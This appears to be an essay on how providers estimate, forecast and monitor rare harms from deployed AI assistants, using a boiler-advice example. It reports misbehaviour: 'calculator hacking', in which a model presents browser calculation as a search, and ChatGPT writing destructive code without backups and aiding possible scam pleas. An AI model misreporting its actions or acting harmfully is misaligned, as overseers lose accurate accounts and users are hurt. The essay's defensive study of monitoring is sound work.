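Suppose the provider sorts 100,000 random conversations by task, and 2,000 tasks appear only once. The chance that the next conversation involves a task absent from the sample is about 2,000/100,000, or 2%. At 10 million conversations a day, about 200,000 a day would involve tasks absent from the sample.

This works because, when one conversation is removed from the sample, its task is new to the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of conversations with such tasks therefore gives an estimate of how often a new conversation will involve a new task.

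*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical bound on the estimate's error. For this sample, the bound means with at least 95% confidence that the true figure is within 1.6 percentage points of the estimate, or between 0.4% and 3.6%. A million conversations would shrink the margin to about 0.5 points.

The guarantee holds only if conversations are independent and the mix of uses does not change. If the assistant later gains a new ability, such as controlling home appliances, the estimate does not cover the tasks that follow. A single user who sends the same odd request five times also makes that task look more common than it is, though the provider can avoid this by sampling one conversation per user.

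The answer also depends on how broadly each kind of use is defined. The boiler questions are not new if "household repairs" is one kind, but if every model of boiler is a separate kind, many more kinds will appear only once in the sample. Pal and colleagues point out that merging categories can only make the unseen share look smaller. They also suggest counting kinds that appear fewer than some minimum number of times, since a single example shows that a use exists but is not enough to measure how well the system handles it.

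Clio can't supply the count needed for the Good–Turing estimate, because the estimate depends on the number of tasks that appear only once and Clio drops the smallest clusters. A provider would have to count those tasks separately.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't show which unseen uses are dangerous. Most of the 200,000 conversations are probably harmless, and the boiler advice may be in the other 98%.

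### When a program can recognise unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to flag each unfamiliar input as it arrives. A program trained only on familiar examples predicts whether each new input comes from the same source.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm can, in principle, learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Roughly, detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate for every permitted kind of unfamiliar input. The paper gives a necessary condition for learnability and proves that it isn't met in several settings, so no algorithm can succeed in general in those settings. It also proves that detection is learnable in some more restricted settings.

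The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), describes two obstacles. One is overlap, which occurs when the same message can come from a familiar use or a new one, so the two can't be told apart from the message alone. A question about resetting a boiler could come from a qualified engineer, whose questions are familiar, or from a tenant who has never opened a boiler.

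The other obstacle remains even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The program must estimate where the familiar region ends from a limited number of familiar examples, and many boundaries fit them. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable in this general setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages with a maximum length meet this condition, but there are too many possible messages for anyone to collect a useful share of them.

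The positive results cover cases such as images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. They showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn to tell them apart, even if it may use as many examples as a particular case requires. Detection becomes possible if a gap of known size separates the two groups. The algorithm can then accept any input whose distance from a familiar example is smaller than the gap. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate.

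The boiler questions probably have no such gap around them, since they resemble ordinary questions about heating, appliances and repairs. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector, there is some source of unfamiliar inputs on which it does no better than guessing.

These theorems concern guarantees, and a detector without a guarantee can still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing methods do reasonably well on standard tests, perhaps because those tests have convenient properties. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many detectors rely on a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into known categories. These detectors measure whether the classifier responds unusually to an input or has low confidence in its category, neither of which is the same as the input being new.

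Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a common method could recognise pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The method scored 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The classifier's training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so it treated the dogs like cats. The method can also make the opposite error, flagging a blurry picture of a cat as unfamiliar because the classifier is unsure how to label it. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't fix the mismatch between what such methods measure and whether a picture is unfamiliar.

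Most of this research uses image classifiers, so the scores don't carry over to a text assistant, though the mismatch probably does. A program that flags unusual messages would catch garbled text and rare languages but could easily miss a clearly written question about a boiler. It can give reviewers leads, but a week with few flags is poor evidence that nobody has found a new use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

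If someone can name the behaviour, a small test can reveal more than whether it occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers are partly random. A question that gets a safe answer today may have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous one. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few questions where it is highest, so they forecast how high it will go:

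1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each test question, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare such a question is in the test.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer questions.

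The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line here.

Suppose a provider tests 1,000 boiler questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses two points instead of ten.

| How rare the question is | Chance of dangerous advice when someone asks it | Source |
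|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, −ln p falls by a third each time the questions become ten times rarer, from 13.8 to 9.2, then to 6.1 and 4.1. If the provider asked each of its 1,000 questions once, it would almost certainly see no dangerous advice. But the forecast implies that 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets dangerous advice about once in every 60 attempts.

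Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the true risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

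Forecasts accurate only to within a factor of ten are often good enough to separate a negligible risk from one that needs attention. The bigger limitations are that the method forecasts only one named behaviour and assumes that people will ask the same mix of questions after release as in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, though a smaller experiment that sampled answers also gave good forecasts. The researchers never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, whereas one day of the example assistant's traffic is 10,000 times the size of a 1,000-question test.

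Several later papers have improved the measurement of rare behaviours:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deliberately makes an unsafe version of a model so that harmful answers appear more often, then corrects for the change. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth.
- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims at precise estimates for individual rare events. These could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.
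- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a rare behaviour through a series of milder ones. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold of severity, 10% of those pass the next, and so on for four thresholds, the final probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

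None of these gives the rate of harm in real use. Eshra and colleagues, for example, generate their prompts artificially and warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model comes closer to real use. But according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The boiler advice, at one in 100 million conversations, is about 500 times rarer.

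*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* also reports weaker results than the 92% figure quoted earlier. That figure covers only some of the types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. Across all tracked types that changed this much, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better for most of the types that changed a lot.

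The method's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which OpenAI can probably reduce. However, an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found calculator hacking before that model's release, without anyone having to describe it first. This is evidence that replayed conversations can reveal new behaviours if the behaviours are common enough to appear in the sample.

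### Limiting what can go wrong

Restricting what an agent may do limits harm nobody has foreseen. If the online shop lets its agent issue at most 50 refunds a day of up to $100 each, wrong refunds can't cost it more than $5,000 a day, whatever the cause. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's. They also recommend restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account, with checks the agent can't switch off.

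Permissions also make detection easier, even for tasks nobody planned. Once there is a list of allowed actions, monitors can treat any attempt to go outside it as possibly harmful, log each refused action, and use the usual number of refusals as a baseline.

But permissions do little about harmful advice, because it is the user who bypasses the boiler's cut-off. They also make an agent less useful. People want a general-purpose agent with access to email, files and payments because it can do many more things than its provider thought of.

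Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a fault can affect before someone finds it. In the table's hypothetical example, the provider gives the assistant to 1% of users for two weeks, which produces 1.4 million conversations. The example includes a detector for the harm, with the same 60% coverage and 50% sensitivity as before.

| Harm rate | Harms in the two-week stage | Chance of detecting at least one | Harms in two weeks of full release |
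|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 99% | 1,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.4 | 34% | 140 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.014 | 0.4% | 1.4 |

The provider will almost certainly detect the most common of these harms during the stage, and about 14 people will be affected instead of 1,400. It will almost certainly not detect the rarest, but two weeks without a detection would still be compatible with about 70 such harms a day after full release, by the rule of three adjusted for coverage and sensitivity.

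A small stage also lets the provider examine the traffic more closely. Reading 1,000 conversations a day covers 1% of the traffic during the stage but only 0.01% after full release. However, the first users may be unrepresentative. For example, few will ask about boilers if most of them are software developers.

### Looking for harm that nobody has described

A monitor can also look for signs that accompany many kinds of harm. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In these conversations, ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

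The method found problems that a provider might not have listed. One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet program to delete selected data, and the code it wrote deleted entire rows without a backup. In another conversation, ChatGPT helped someone write increasingly intense pleas for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The model flagged this conversation because the messages described distress, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

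Conversations that are more likely than others to contain a problem are worth reviewing, but they may contain only a small share of all problems. For example, if mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a problem, they contain only about 10% of all problems. If reviewing them raised the sensitivity to an undescribed harm from almost nothing to 10%, a harm that occurs once in 100 million conversations would first be detected after about five and a half months instead of decades, but it would have happened about 17 times by then.

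The improvement also depends on the user noticing a problem during the conversation. The person with the boiler leaves satisfied because the heating works again. A landlord who gets a persuasive letter is also satisfied, and the tenant isn't in the conversation.

Random review doesn't depend on anyone's mood, but someone who reads 1,000 conversations a day would come across the boiler advice only about once in 274 years. Suppose instead that a program flags the 10,000 most unusual conversations each day, and that these include half of the harmful ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of the flagged conversations a day would see the first case after about 200 days, on average. But this method will never find harmful conversations that look ordinary, so it makes sense to split review time between unusual and random cases, especially since the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate are valid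 only for random samples.

A provider that keeps logs can search old conversations for problems it has only just learned about. Suppose a heating engineer reports the boiler problem, and the provider builds a detector that finds half the cases. Thirty days of complete logs would contain about three cases, so the provider would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. Six months of logs would contain about 18, of which the detector would find about nine. The provider could then warn those users before more of their boilers leak, and estimate how common the advice is. Anthropic found past intrusions this way, by searching transcripts after learning what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure.

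Later models might also find problems in stored conversations that every current monitor misses. Sheahan found that newer models were better at recognising misbehaviour in conversations, and that a model released only about a year earlier had not been capable enough for this work. Searching old logs later would come too late for anyone already harmed, and keeping them for that long raises the privacy problems described earlier.

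### The dispute over gradual release

Because of these limits, people disagree about how to release new systems. One side argues that providers should release them gradually and learn from what happens. Sheahan argues that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, however extensive the testing. If so, waiting longer before release leaves many failures undiscovered. Releasing a weaker model to a few people reveals some of them while the damage is still small, and records of that use make later tests more realistic.

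Irreversible harm may come before the first detection. In the boiler example, the monitor has only a 30% chance of catching any particular case, so it has a 70% chance of missing the first one. Even a perfect monitor of completed harm can't raise an alert until someone has been hurt. That may be tolerable for a wrong refund, which the shop can reverse, but not for a death, and much less for help with a weapon that kills thousands. Releasing the system in stages doesn't solve this. With fewer users, the harms are spread over a longer time, but the average number up to the first detection stays the same.

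The chance of getting a warning before the first serious harm depends heavily on whether there are near misses that the monitor can detect. If there are 50 near misses for every harm and the monitor detects 30% of them, it will detect about 15 per harm, and the chance that the first harm comes before any warning is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If there are no near misses, or the monitor can't detect them, the chance is 100%. Jones and colleagues suggest that a provider could also track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and forecast how much longer it can continue the deployment at low risk, but this again requires someone to have named the behaviour in advance.

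It also matters whether the provider can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. If it publishes the model's parameters, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded, so a gradual release no longer offers the same protection once it reaches that stage.

It is also uncertain how much developers can learn about a new release from the one before it. OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model or one with new tools. If an assistant has answered questions about boilers safely for a year, that is some evidence that a successor will also answer them safely, but much weaker evidence that an agent will be safe when it can change the boiler's settings itself.

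Gradual release therefore makes sense when harms are fairly common, leave traces and can be put right. It helps much less with a rare, irreversible harm that has no near misses, because a small release will probably look safe whether or not the danger is real. Keeping a system away from the public doesn't remove the risk either, as the intrusions during testing in 2026 showed. For the worst harms, a provider needs protection that works before anything has gone wrong, such as withholding the ability or permission that would make the harm possible. For example, the agent could read the boiler's fault codes but have no means of overriding its safety cut-off.
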